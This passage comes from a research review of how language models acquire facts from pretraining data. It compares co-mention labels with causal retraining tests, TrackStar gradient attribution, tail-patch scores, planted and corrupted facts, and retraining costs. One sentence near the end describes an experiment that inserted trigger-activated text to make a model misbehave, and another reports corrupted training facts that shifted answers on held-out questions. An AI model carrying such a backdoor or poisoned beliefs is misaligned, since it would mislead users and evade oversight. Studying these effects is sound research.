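| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 5% | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

Replacing the co-mentions lowered accuracy in all four settings, but accuracy stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer for the relation. Nadkarni and colleagues reason that if the model had learned these facts only from recent co-mentions, accuracy should have dropped to that baseline. Replacing every document that mentions either entity suppressed the learning completely, at both model sizes and in every window.

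The majority baseline only roughly estimates how a model would do if it had learned nothing. It may be too low for some facts, because a few ParaRel answers appear in the question, as in "Colchester Community Stadium is owned by Colchester". It is probably too high for most facts, because the model had got all the target facts wrong at earlier checkpoints and so, without any learning, should do worse on them than a fixed guess. In related runs on multiple-choice questions that the original model had not yet learned, control models got only 12% to 21% right, below the majority baseline of 25% to 28%. Models may therefore have learned more without co-mentions than the published gap indicates.

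Accuracy on all other ParaRel facts hardly changed, even when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either entity. This is good evidence that the altered text didn't just make the model worse overall, but it isn't conclusive. The model had only just learned the target facts, and such facts are probably easier to disturb than facts it knows well. Accuracy also can't fall on facts the model never gets right, so including them makes the control group's average look more stable. Runs with the same number of documents replaced at random would have been a stronger check.

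When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the co-mentions with documents about the same relation but other entities, accuracy fell about as much as when they used unrelated text. The drop therefore comes from losing text about the particular pair, not from losing text about the relation in general, such as citizenship. In the fine-tuning results, by contrast, the most damaging examples also affected other facts with the same relations. The two results are compatible because the replay experiment did not use a gradient-based method to choose the documents.

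### How many co-mentions state the fact

Both teams checked what the documents on their lists contain. Kandpal and colleagues read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 trivia questions. They found that 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. For example, one question asks which New York building by a certain architect was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A document that names the architect of the Chrysler Building but doesn't mention its height or bricks counts as partly relevant.

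Nadkarni and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 judge, for 20 documents per question, whether each contained enough information to answer the question. The documents were chosen by BM25, by DPR, which compares texts by learned numerical representations instead of shared words, and, for ParaRel, by co-mentions. Between 9.8% and 61.3% of the documents contained enough, depending on the test and the search method. For ParaRel, co-mentions did about as well as BM25. One of the researchers also judged a smaller sample by hand and agreed moderately with GPT-5 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

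These checks show how many of the listed documents state the fact, but a removal experiment depends more on how many fact-stating documents are missing from the list. Removing some irrelevant documents does little harm if other text takes their place. Overlooking even a few relevant ones can leave the model able to recall the fact, because it can learn a redundant fact from any sufficient source that remains. Neither team measured how many documents their list missed. Nadkarni and colleagues searched for exact strings, so they would have missed a page that calls Gabriel Axel a Danish director without naming Denmark. Akyürek and colleagues warn of errors in the semi-automatic T-REx labels behind FTRACE-TREX, and a missing label would weaken a removal test more than an extra one.

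Some evidence suggests that documents that state an answer matter more than documents that are only on the same topic. Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the replay experiment on questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQ, three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science. Many of these questions don't have a clear subject and object, so the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that BM25 or DPR ranked highest for each question. Replacing BM25's choices lowered scores by 12.7 to 41.5 points. Replacing DPR's lowered them by 3.8 to 30.4 points, and by less than BM25's in every comparison. GPT-5 had also judged more of BM25's documents to be relevant, so the set with more relevant documents had the larger effect.

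The amount of text removed may explain part of this difference. In the SciQ runs with the smaller model, for example, BM25's documents made up 18.9% of the tokens in the window and DPR's only 10.3%. Even after BM25's documents were removed, accuracy stayed about 20 points or more above the majority baseline on all three tests. In exploratory runs, removing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 changed very little, so whatever supported the remaining correct answers was apparently not ranked just below the cut-off.

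### Adding the documents earlier

Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took facts that the model learned in the next stretch of training and moved their co-mentions from that stretch into the current one, replacing unrelated text and changing between 1.3% and 9.9% of the documents. Accuracy on these facts rose well above both the control runs and the majority baseline, at both model sizes and in every window, while other facts were again almost unaffected.

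Some of the facts remained unlearned, although the original model knew all of them one stretch later. Nadkarni and colleagues take this as a sign that other documents also contribute. They are probably right, but expecting retrained models to learn 100% of the facts is too strict. In the multiple-choice experiments, control models retrained on unaltered text correctly answered only 78% to 90% of the questions that the original model had just learned. A fair target for the moved documents would be the accuracy of models retrained on the unaltered next stretch, which is likely to be well below 100%.

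On the multiple-choice tests, adding BM25's documents raised accuracy by 7.5 to 47.5 points, and adding DPR's documents changed it by −1.6 to +37.7 points. The gains were much larger in the 7-billion-parameter model, which improved by 40.1 points on MMLU with BM25's documents, compared with 7.8 for the smaller model. The effects of removing documents did not differ consistently between the two model sizes. The smaller effects deserve little weight, because each setting had only three runs and the OpenBookQA tests had only about 50 questions, so one question was worth about 2 points.

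The additions and removals suggest that, for many facts, the co-mentions in a given stretch of training are neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to learn the fact during that stretch, but they make it more likely. They are therefore causes in the ordinary sense, but a list of them is incomplete as ground truth for attribution.

### Documents that mention only one of the entities

The strongest result in the replay experiment is that the model didn't learn the fact at all once every document mentioning either entity was removed. The model had already trained on the text from before the window, including documents that mention both entities, but that evidently wasn't enough alone. Something in the documents that name only one of the two entities must have helped.

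It is hard to tell what that was, because the replacement affected between 28% and 53% of all tokens in the four windows. For a fact about Denmark, it removed every page containing the word "Denmark", so the model may have become less likely to answer "Denmark" to any question. The control facts stayed stable, which is evidence against this because many of them are also about countries. But the experiment doesn't separate documents about a fact's subject from documents about its object.

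*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) comes closer to separating them and includes the random control that the replay experiment lacks. In its experiment, a model continued pretraining on Persian text and then answered factual questions in Persian. When every sentence naming both a fact's subject and its object was removed, the model reached 30.1% on the paper's Non-Transfer score. When every sentence naming the subject was removed, it reached 24.4%, practically the same as the base model's 24.1%. This second removal took out 8.50% of the Persian tokens. Removing 7.79% at random left accuracy almost unchanged.

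The amount of missing text therefore doesn't explain the loss, at least in that setting, and removing mentions of the subject was enough even with other mentions of the object left in place. The paper suggests that the model had learned facts from documents where the subject and object appear in different sentences. That can't explain the OLMo 2 result, because Nadkarni and colleagues replaced whole documents. A sentence-level search misses some sources because the subject and object are mentioned further apart, but a document-level search must also miss sources of some other kind.

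An earlier finding by Kandpal and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They counted documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer. Among questions with fewer than five co-mentions, neither count was related to accuracy, and they concluded that both entities have to appear together. But their models had to write out the answers to questions about rare facts, which they seldom managed. The OLMo 2 models only had to rank the right answer above other candidates, and partial knowledge about the subject may be enough for that. The lack of a correlation among questions that a model nearly always fails is also weak evidence that single mentions do nothing.

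### The limits of short windows

Each of these experiments has a different limitation. Kandpal and colleagues retrained for all of pretraining, but compared only two runs, one of which had fewer steps. Yu and colleagues had the best controls, but tested only fine-tuning, on a small model and 50 facts. The replay experiments use real pretraining data and repeated runs, but cover only a few hundred steps near the beginning.

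A window that covers 5% to 25% of the training so far leaves most of the earlier co-mentions in place. A model that still recalls a fact after retraining may have learned it from documents it trained on a thousand steps before. Removing the co-mentions from the entire history would probably have a larger effect, but these results don't show how much larger. The replay experiment is therefore biased towards finding that co-mentions in general don't account for recall. The fine-tuning experiments don't have this weakness, because they removed the labelled examples from the whole fine-tuning set, yet they found an even smaller role for the labels.

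The choice of facts has the opposite effect. Nadkarni and colleagues tested facts that changed from wrong to right in the window under study. These facts are near the threshold between wrong and right, so a small change in the data can decide the answer. Removing a few hundred steps' worth of documents would hardly affect a fact that the model already knew by a wide margin. Most of the ParaRel facts that these models learn early are also fairly common knowledge, and the models have learned at least 80% of them by step 4,000 of the 1B run and step 3,000 of the 7B run. Facts that a model learns only after hundreds of thousands of steps may depend on far fewer documents.

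Above all, a short window measures when a model learns a fact, not whether it will know the fact at the end of training. A model that can't name Gabriel Axel's country at step 2,000, because his pages were missing from the last 500 steps, will see other pages about him later and may well have learned his country by step 2,500. Likewise, moving the documents forward let the model learn some facts one stretch early. To find out whether the finished model would have lacked the fact, an experimenter would have to keep the documents out of all the remaining text and train to the end.

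## Why stating a fact and causing its recall come apart

For any question, documents fall into four kinds, depending on whether they state the fact that answers it and whether they raise a model's recall of that fact.

| | Training on it raises recall | Training on it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| States the fact | A biography of the painter Jacques-Louis David that says he was born in Paris | Yet another page that puts Munich in Germany |
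| Doesn't state the fact | A page that puts van Scheltema's birth in Amsterdam, when the question is about his native language | A podcast announcement, when the question is where Cadillac was founded |

All the examples except the Munich one come from Chang and colleagues, whose gradient-based method ranked the biography, the birthplace page and the podcast first for their respective questions. A high rank is only an estimate of a causal effect, and for the podcast the estimate is clearly bad.

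Co-mention labels and causal tests agree about the biography and the podcast but disagree about the Munich page and the birthplace page. Web text contains many documents like the last two.

### TrackStar and the tail-patch

The best evidence on this disagreement in pretraining comes from an 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues trained for two passes over C4. Their method, TrackStar, refines the gradient dot product and scores a passage for a question in five steps.

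1. Compute the gradient of the model's prediction error on the passage, and on the question with its right answer.
2. Divide each number in a gradient by its typical size during training, so that a few large ones don't dominate.
3. Compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Shrink the directions that many passages or many questions share, such as those that reflect the question template.
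5. Scale both gradients to length one and take their dot product.

Without the scaling in step 5, long passages on any topic tend to rank first because their gradients are large. In a simpler version of the method, scaling alone raised the MRR on C4 from 0.003 to 0.252.

To test whether the chosen texts affect the model, they use the tail-patch, one extra training step on a single text from the finished model:

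tail-patch(d) = p(answer after one step on d) − p(answer before)

The table gives this in percentage points, averaged over the ten highest-ranked texts for each of 5,415 facts. Gecko is a text search method that compares learned numerical representations instead of words.

| Texts chosen by | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | Tail-patch, Wikipedia sentences | MRR, all of C4 | Tail-patch, all of C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
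| T-REx labels | – | +0.52 | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |

The text search methods are much better at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar finds raise the probability of the answer more than twice as much. The length of the lists doesn't explain this, because with only the top text for each fact, TrackStar scores +1.90 and the labelled sentences score +0.89. The order of TrackStar, labels and BM25 depends a little on the wording of the question. BM25 ties with the labels under one of two alternative templates, but TrackStar scores highest under every template.

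### What a tail-patch leaves out

A tail-patch adds a text at the end of training, which is very different from removing it from training altogether. Suppose a model learned a fact from a single article and now gives the right answer with 99% probability. Another training step on that article can raise the probability by at most one percentage point, even though the model would never have known the fact without it. A text with a large tail-patch score may also have made no difference during training, because other texts supplied the same information.

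Another problem with the Wikipedia results is that the candidates are sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, and the model, which trained on C4, may never have seen many of them. A sentence outside the training data can't be the source of anything the model knows, however much the model would learn from it now. The C4 candidates were all in the training data, but the model had already trained on each passage twice, so the tail-patch measures the effect of a third exposure.

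A single text also determines the whole step here, whereas each pretraining step averaged over 1,024 sequences. Chang and colleagues record the probability immediately after the step, before any forgetting of the kind that removed most of the early gains in the OLMo 2 planting experiment.

The tail-patch somewhat favours gradient-based methods, but it doesn't guarantee them a good score. One version of TRAK, a gradient-based method, scored −0.02 on the Wikipedia sentences. Tail-patch scores from different papers are not comparable. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, uses the same name for a single step on 128 documents at once and measures the change in log-probability.

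Retraining results also suggest, at least in fine-tuning, that the texts stating a fact are not always the ones that most affect its recall. Besides their mT5 experiments, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a sample from FTRACE-TREX. BM25 put 87% of the labelled texts in its top 50, while LESS, a gradient-based method, put 4% there. Yet the model answered 29% of the test questions correctly when retrained without LESS's top ten texts, and 39% when retrained without BM25's. These results include no control run with nothing removed, so they can only rank the two methods.

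### Documents that state the fact but don't raise recall

Some of these documents don't state the fact, because co-mention labels contain errors. Chang and colleagues also filled gaps in the T-REx labels by string matching, which they acknowledge slightly favours word-based search. But label errors can't explain most of the gap. On C4, they replaced the labels with a language model's judgments of whether a passage supports the fact. A manual check of 200 passages found that the model was wrong about 12% of the time. With its judgments as labels, BM25's MRR was still twice TrackStar's.

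Other documents state the fact, but the model would have learned it without them, as in the overdetermined cases. Still others appear after the model already gives the right answer with high probability, so they can raise that probability only slightly. Chang and colleagues show this saturation in the tail-patch scores on Wikipedia sentences by separating the facts that the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

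| Texts chosen by | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx labels | +0.32 | +1.10 |
| BM25 | +0.30 | +0.66 |
| TrackStar | +0.69 | +1.42 |

The labelled sentences helped more than three times as much with facts the model didn't know as with facts it knew. TrackStar's score was 2.2 times that of the labelled sentences for known facts but only 1.3 times for unknown ones, although its lead in percentage points hardly changed. The labelled sentences therefore did poorly partly because of when the test takes place.

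Saturation can also make attribution miss a document that taught the model a fact. For example, the model correctly answers that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, but TrackStar's top passage is about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned early that Munich is in Germany, so the relevant gradients had become very small by the final checkpoint. This is probably common, because *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models learn many frequent facts early in pretraining.

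Finally, a model may learn something from the document that doesn't help it answer the question. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models easily learn from narrative text which words occur together, but that this knowledge transfers poorly to questions that require reasoning. Models learned the fact significantly better from text that only implied the connection between two entities. A plain statement may therefore improve recall when the question resembles its wording, but not when the question requires another reasoning step.

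### Documents that raise recall without stating the fact

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages for each fact by what they contain. For facts with between 100 and 1,000 co-mentions in C4, close to 40% of the passages stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one entity's name. Across all facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Rarer facts had more partial matches, such as the passage naming the professor who shares a first name with Alemayehu Shumye. Passages that stated the fact were also less common for facts with more than 10,000 co-mentions, perhaps because of saturation and because some of these "facts" involve entities with names like "City".

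Such passages can help through a chain of facts, as with van Scheltema's birthplace and native language. Nadkarni and colleagues list chains across documents as one possible reason OLMo 2 still learned facts after they replaced the co-mentions.

The model can also apply a general pattern. If it has learned from many biographies that people from Bulgaria speak Bulgarian, it can correctly answer what language someone speaks when all it has learned about them is that they are from Bulgaria. All of those biographies contributed to the answer. TrackStar's top passage for the question of whom Disneyland is named after seems to be an example of this, since it is about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw.

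Jiao and colleagues' experiment with corrupted facts provides much stronger evidence, because it compares trained models. For a set of common answers, they replaced the right answer with a fixed wrong one in half of the training examples. For instance, they replaced Italy with Canada as the country where caciocavallo cheese was created. The fine-tuned model then also gave Canada as the country where Pietro Ferrero died, although they had held that question out of training. Llama 3.1 8B gave the substituted answer to 44% of the held-out questions, compared with 2% without this training. Examples about cheese and other unrelated subjects had evidently changed the model's answer about Ferrero.

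Some documents just make a common answer more likely. Chang and colleagues' model wrongly answers "English" when asked which language "Présent" is in. One of the top passages is a web page that repeatedly states that an entry is only available in English and a few other languages.

These routes could explain why models can answer questions about facts that apparently no training sentence states. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and gave them a multiple-choice test. They modelled the probability of a right answer as

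P(correct) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

where x is the number of sentences that mention both entities, and α depends on the model. With no such sentences, the formula gives 12%, while guessing among the roughly 32 options in an average question would give about 3%. The difference may come from related facts and educated guesses, but also from sentences that the name matching missed. The 12% is only a rough estimate, because the curve fits poorly at the other end. For the best model, it predicts 62% at 1,024 sentences, whereas the model got 85% right on facts with at least that many.

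### Errors in the attribution methods

A gradient-based method can also rank a document highly by mistake, so a list of influential texts that don't state the fact may overstate how often such texts matter. Yu and colleagues planted documents containing invented routing rules that the model could not have learned from any other source. The usual score ranked one of the right documents 1,499th out of 1,500, but a score using log-odds gradients ranked it 12th. The usual score gave most weight to the names of items, while the log-odds score emphasized the words for the outcome, which was what the question asked about.

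Length scaling introduces a different error. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia and ranked sentences by influence using K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC. Of the ten most influential sentences per fact, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

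Overall, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the fact's entities, and just 19% mentioned both. This is weaker evidence that single mentions matter than it looks, because the retraining that Sindlinger and colleagues used to select the facts can't show which kind of sentence mattered. They trained a second model without the sentences that mention both entities, but they also removed sentences that mention just one, unless that entity had 30,000 or more mentions. They then kept the 261 facts that only the first model knew.

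Many of the 261 facts may also differ between the two models by chance. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on 3,221 facts, a net loss of about 100, so the second model must have learned about 160 facts that the first one lacked. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers, but they trained the models on differently ordered data with only one seed, so noise could have caused both the gains and the losses.

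In Chang and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia sentences, methods with higher tail-patch scores were also better at finding the labelled sentences. A plain gradient dot product had an MRR of 0.064 and a tail-patch score of +0.35. Scaling the gradients to length one raised these to 0.266 and +0.65, and the full method reached 0.365 and +0.90. One might expect the opposite pattern if most influential texts didn't state the fact. Better methods may therefore close some of the gap, but they can't close all of it, because the labelled sentences' own tail-patch score of +0.52 doesn't depend on any ranking.

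### Whether the two standards converge as models grow

Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and with more training, so its top-ranked texts stated the fact more often. They conclude that more capable models rely more on such texts, but note that the gap between stating a fact and causing its recall remains large even for the 8-billion-parameter model.

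TrackStar's MRR was about the same for facts the model got right (0.358) and wrong (0.379), which is evidence against the alternative explanation that retrieval is easier with larger models because they know more of the facts. Another possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that gradients from larger models are less noisy. The method would then find more labelled sentences even if larger models learned facts in the same way as smaller ones. Ruling this out would require retraining models of each size without the fact-stating documents and comparing the effects on recall.

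Later work is mixed on whether the gap narrows with scale. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) repeats the conclusion that it does, but only when describing earlier research. On FTRACE-TREX, Jiao and colleagues found that recall didn't rise steadily with model size. LESS had a recall@50 of 0.174 on Pythia 1B, 0.165 on Llama 3.2 1B and 0.036 on Llama 3.1 8B. This is weak evidence against a narrowing gap, because they fine-tuned models from different families, and the largest probably knew many of the facts beforehand. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite Ruis and colleagues, who found that in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The gap is therefore substantial even in large models, but these figures don't show whether it shrinks with scale.

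For grammar, the trend may go the other way. Sindlinger and colleagues traced the choice of "himself" in sentences like "The boy hurt himself". The most influential sentences contained this construction more often for models trained on less text. With more training, more of the most influential sentences contained related constructions. The convergence is best treated as a plausible finding about one method on one family of models.

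### Fact tracing and behaviour tracing

Behaviour tracing looks for the training documents that made a model act in a certain way, such as following a rule of grammar. Most texts that shape a behaviour don't describe it, so a tracing method rarely has to choose between documents that state the behaviour and documents that cause it. The only sensible way to judge the method is by whether the documents it finds caused the behaviour. For example, a model can learn to prefer "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore" without any text that explains the rule. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that use words like "anymore" correctly, accuracy on this contrast fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

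Tracing a false answer is often closer to behaviour tracing than to fact tracing. Chang and colleagues' model got 1,592 questions wrong, and TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer for 28.5% of them. Many of these supported answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. For most of the other wrong answers, there may be no source that makes the false claim, and a developer who searches only for passages stating it will miss the partial matches and common answers that led to the guess.

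### Which answer key to use

The main argument for the causal key is that it predicts what would happen if a developer deleted the documents, which the retraining experiments showed co-mention labels don't do. A causal key also depends on the model, as it should, because no document can have caused a model to recall a fact it doesn't recall. T-REx assigns the same sentences to a fact for both the 154-million-parameter model, which recalls 16.3% of such facts, and the 8-billion-parameter model, which recalls twice as many.

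Labels require far fewer resources than retraining, however, and cover natural facts on a scale that retraining can't match. They also suit a reader who wants to check a claim. Someone who asks where Alemayehu Shumye died needs a text about him. A page about a professor in California is useless to them, even if it led the model to the right answer. For this purpose, the supporting text doesn't need to have been in the training data.

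A developer can also show related training texts without claiming that they caused the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, ranks training texts by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to that of its output, and states that this is "similarity not causation". This is reasonable as long as users don't mistake the texts for an explanation of how the model came to its answer.

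Matlin and colleagues propose instead to judge attribution by how well it guides decisions about pretraining. They add that the texts that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. This standard suits developers choosing data, but a method could meet it without identifying the source of any particular fact.

The goal of fact tracing is to find the documents responsible for what a model says, so the causal key is the right one for judging it, while labels are the right key for judging how well a method finds sources. A low score against the key for one purpose doesn't mean that a method built for the other has failed. Reporting both scores for every method, as Chang and colleagues do, shows the difference.

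Planted facts seem to avoid this problem, because the same documents can both state a fact and cause the model to recall it. Jiao and colleagues report that the two standards agree for their corrupted facts. On Llama 3.1 8B, all five methods ranked in the same order by how many labelled documents they found and by how much removing their top documents reduced the substituted answers. On the real facts of FTRACE-TREX, however, BM25 was best by the labels and LESS was best by retraining.

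But the design of a planting experiment narrows the gap between stating a fact and causing its recall. When planted facts link random names, a model can't learn them in other ways, so the documents that state a fact and the documents that cause its recall almost have to be the same, apart from the effects of redundancy and saturation. Their agreement is therefore little evidence about natural facts. In the corrupted data, the labels even include documents that raise recall without stating the fact. No training example stated the held-out answers, so the labelled documents must be ones that share the substitution, like the example about the cheese.

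Planted facts are still a useful test of attribution methods, because a method's failure to find the only possible source of a fact can't be due to wrong labels. Experimenters could also plant the kind of document these tests lack, one that influences an answer without stating it. For example, they might invent a country and its language, write biographies of people who were born there and speak it, and add one person whose birthplace is given but whose language is never mentioned. Control runs without the other biographies would then measure how much those biographies contribute to the model's answer about the last person's language.

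## What retraining costs and how one run can serve many facts

Keeping a fact's documents out of the whole of pretraining takes a complete training run for every fact, and Speck and Shepard name this cost as the reason the effect of a single training example is hard to study. A standard formula gives its approximate size:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict a token, a model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing how to change the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of OLMo 2 1B, therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations.

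The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, one such run takes about 17,000 GPU-hours, or 87 days on a server with eight H100s. Actual speeds vary a lot. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens in 15 days on eight H100s, or 18% of the theoretical speed. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) reached about 57% of the older A100's theoretical speed when training *Hubble*, a suite of models for studying memorization.

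The table applies the formula to the 1-billion-parameter model. The second row is the usual test behind the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

| Experiment | Cost in complete runs | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-fact-out, one fact | 1 | 2.4 × 10²² | 17,000 |
| LDS test, 500 half-data runs | 250 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 million |
| Leave-fact-out, 1,000 facts | 1,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 17 million |
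| The same with eight seeds and eight control runs | 8,008 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 130 million |

For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶, including post-training. Testing 1,000 facts once on the small model would take about a quarter as much compute as training a large Claude model, and testing them with eight seeds would take nearly twice as much as training a large Claude model.

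A leading developer could do some of this retraining for a small model, but not for its own best model. The second column of the table is the same for a model of any size, so for a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the LDS test would take 2.5 × 10²⁸, or fifty times the compute of Grok 4. Developers use cheaper computing to train larger models, so it doesn't solve this problem for the newest ones. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

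Almost anyone can train very small models. The 32 GPT-2 runs in *Learned, Then Lost* took about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, a four-hundredth of the number in one run in the table. But a model that small learns few facts, so experimenters have looked for ways to test more facts with each larger run.

### Retraining only the last stage

A treated run and its control are identical until the first document that differs, so they can share all the training before that point. How much this saves depends on when the first planted document appears. In the GPT-2 experiment it appeared at step 200 of 9,536, so sharing the earlier steps would have saved 2%. Banaei and colleagues changed only the last 50 billion of about 4,000 billion tokens, so their treated run used about 1/80 of the compute of a complete one. For the model in the table, 1/80 of a run is 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 H100-hours.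 Testing 1,000 facts one at a time would then take 210,000 H100-hours instead of 17 million.

This kind of replay is possible only if the developer has released the checkpoint from the start of the stage, the training text, and enough information to recover the text's exact order. The checkpoint must include the optimizer state, which holds the running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each parameter change. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the order from the published seed. They checked every planted block against a list they had fixed in advance, and checked a sample of the unchanged blocks before training and after every interruption.

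Each copy of their planted documents started at the beginning of a 4,096-token block, and they later scored the documents in blocks that started at the same place. Ordinary documents often start partway through a block, so their effect would probably be slightly smaller than the one measured.

The larger drawback is that replaying the last stage of training measures only the effect of text seen in that stage. The model may already have learned a real fact from earlier text, which is also a limitation of the batch replays by Nadkarni and colleagues.

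An invented fact appears in no documents before the planted ones, so a late replay captures the planted documents' whole effect, but only for a model that saw them shortly before the end of training. To test how much timing matters, Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, with the same planted texts confined to one half or one quarter of the run. The model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not retained them by the end. The model that saw them only in the last quarter retained more than a model that saw them throughout training.

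All four quarter-length runs packed the same copies into the same amount of text, so the difference between the first and last quarters must come from timing. The comparison with the evenly spread run does not isolate timing, because its copies were also four times as far apart. Even so, planting a fact in the last stage should have a larger effect than scattering the same documents over all of pretraining.

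### Borrowing the control run

Using a released model as the control removes the need for one of the two training runs. Banaei and colleagues did this with AI2's mid-training run. This was harder for Bordt and Pawelczyk, because AI2 trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens and they could train on only 210 billion. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is a poor match for a finished short run, because the learning rate is still high at that point.

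They solved this by following AI2's schedule for 90,000 steps and then lowering the learning rate to zero over another 10,000. For a closely matched control, they trained AI2's checkpoint from step 90,000 through the same final 10,000 steps without any planted text, which took a tenth as many steps as a full run.

A borrowed control is less flexible than one trained for the purpose, because the experimenters can't change its corpus. Banaei and colleagues had to discard 156 candidate documents that overlapped with the earlier data. Wei and colleagues trained their own controls, so they could instead search the corpus shared by both models and delete 7,540 documents that matched their longer planted texts. A released pretraining run also usually has a single seed, so the experimenters can't tell how much of the control's recall of a particular fact is due to chance.

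### Planting many facts at random

Even with both of these savings, one run per fact is wasteful, because a planted fact takes up a tiny part of the training data. An experimenter can invent thousands of facts and let a random draw decide how many documents about each one go into the same run. Some facts get none and serve as the held-out facts:

effect of dose k = average recall of facts with k documents − average recall of facts with none

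The example below has nine invented facts. Recall is the probability the model gives to the right answer.

| Documents per fact | Recall of the three facts | Average | Effect of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2%, 5%, 5% | 4% | – |
| 4 | 3%, 12%, 30% | 15% | +11 points |
| 16 | 20%, 44%, 71% | 45% | +41 points |

Because the draw was random, facts with 16 documents are no easier to guess on average than facts with none, though with only three facts per group they could still be easier by chance. With 1,000 facts per group and answers scored as right or wrong, the experimenter could reliably detect differences as small as about 2.5 percentage points near the bottom of this range.

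We learn much less from the example about any single fact. For one of them, the model gives the right answer a probability of 71%, but nobody measured that probability without documents about the fact. It might have been 2%, or the fact might have been unusually easy to guess. The run also doesn't show what each of the 16 documents did. Going from four documents to 16 added an average of 2.5 points per document, or (45 − 15)/12, but for this fact the first three documents could have had the entire effect.

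One separate control run would supply the missing baseline for every fact. With two runs, it is better to split the facts randomly in half and train one model on each half, using the same seed. Each model is then the control for the other model's facts, as in the comparison of the Harrington and Nicol passages.

Repeating this with eight seeds takes 16 runs and gives eight matched pairs for each of 1,000 facts. Testing the facts one at a time would take 8,008 runs. At full length, the 16 runs need about 270,000 H100-hours. If they cover only the last stage, they need about 3,300 in total, a fifth of the compute for one full-length run.

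With eight pairs of runs, precision for an individual fact is still modest, because the minimum detectable effect is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the difference within a pair.

All of these savings depend on one assumption, that planting one fact doesn't change the model's recall of another.

### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk made the same assumption about whole experiments. They ran ten at once while training the 1.5-billion-parameter model, then repeated the set on models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Together the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training data. One planted fictional knowledge, one planted arithmetic word problems, one leaked answers to benchmark questions, and another inserted text that makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears. Another research team designed the tenth experiment without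 knowing the details of the other nine.

The fictional-knowledge experiment was among the smallest, at 26 million tokens. The target probability of the right answers rose linearly to 0.08. The control algorithm doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training if the probability was more than 5% below the target, and halved the number if it was more than 5% above. These jumps caused sudden spikes, so the algorithm was later changed to limit how much the number could change at once.

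The run used about 6.5 million tokens, or 0.003% of the data, for each of the four passages. Bordt and Pawelczyk treat this as a rough estimate of how much text the model needs to learn such a passage robustly. They note that the estimate depends on the changing dose and on paraphrases written by a small model, which may be less informative than natural text.

If the estimate is about right, it limits how many facts one run can serve. Replacing 1% of 210 billion tokens makes room for about 320 passages at this dose. Thousands of facts fit only if most get far less text, and then many effects may be visible in the log-probability of an answer but not in accuracy.

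The planted text hardly affected the model's general ability. On 10,000 benchmark questions that none of the experiments had leaked, the model trained with the planted text scored 55.15% and the control scored 55.51%. Five of the experiments also reproduced other researchers' findings. For example, accuracy on leaked benchmark questions rose by about 1 percentage point when each question was leaked four times, and by 19 points when each was leaked 144 times.

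These replications are more reassuring about the direction of the effects than about their size. Bordt and Pawelczyk aimed to reproduce the original studies' conclusions, often with a different model or at a different stage of training. They did not train the same model for the full 210 billion tokens with only one of the experiments. If the other nine had made an effect a third larger or smaller, the replication would probably still have counted as a success.

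### A test for interactions

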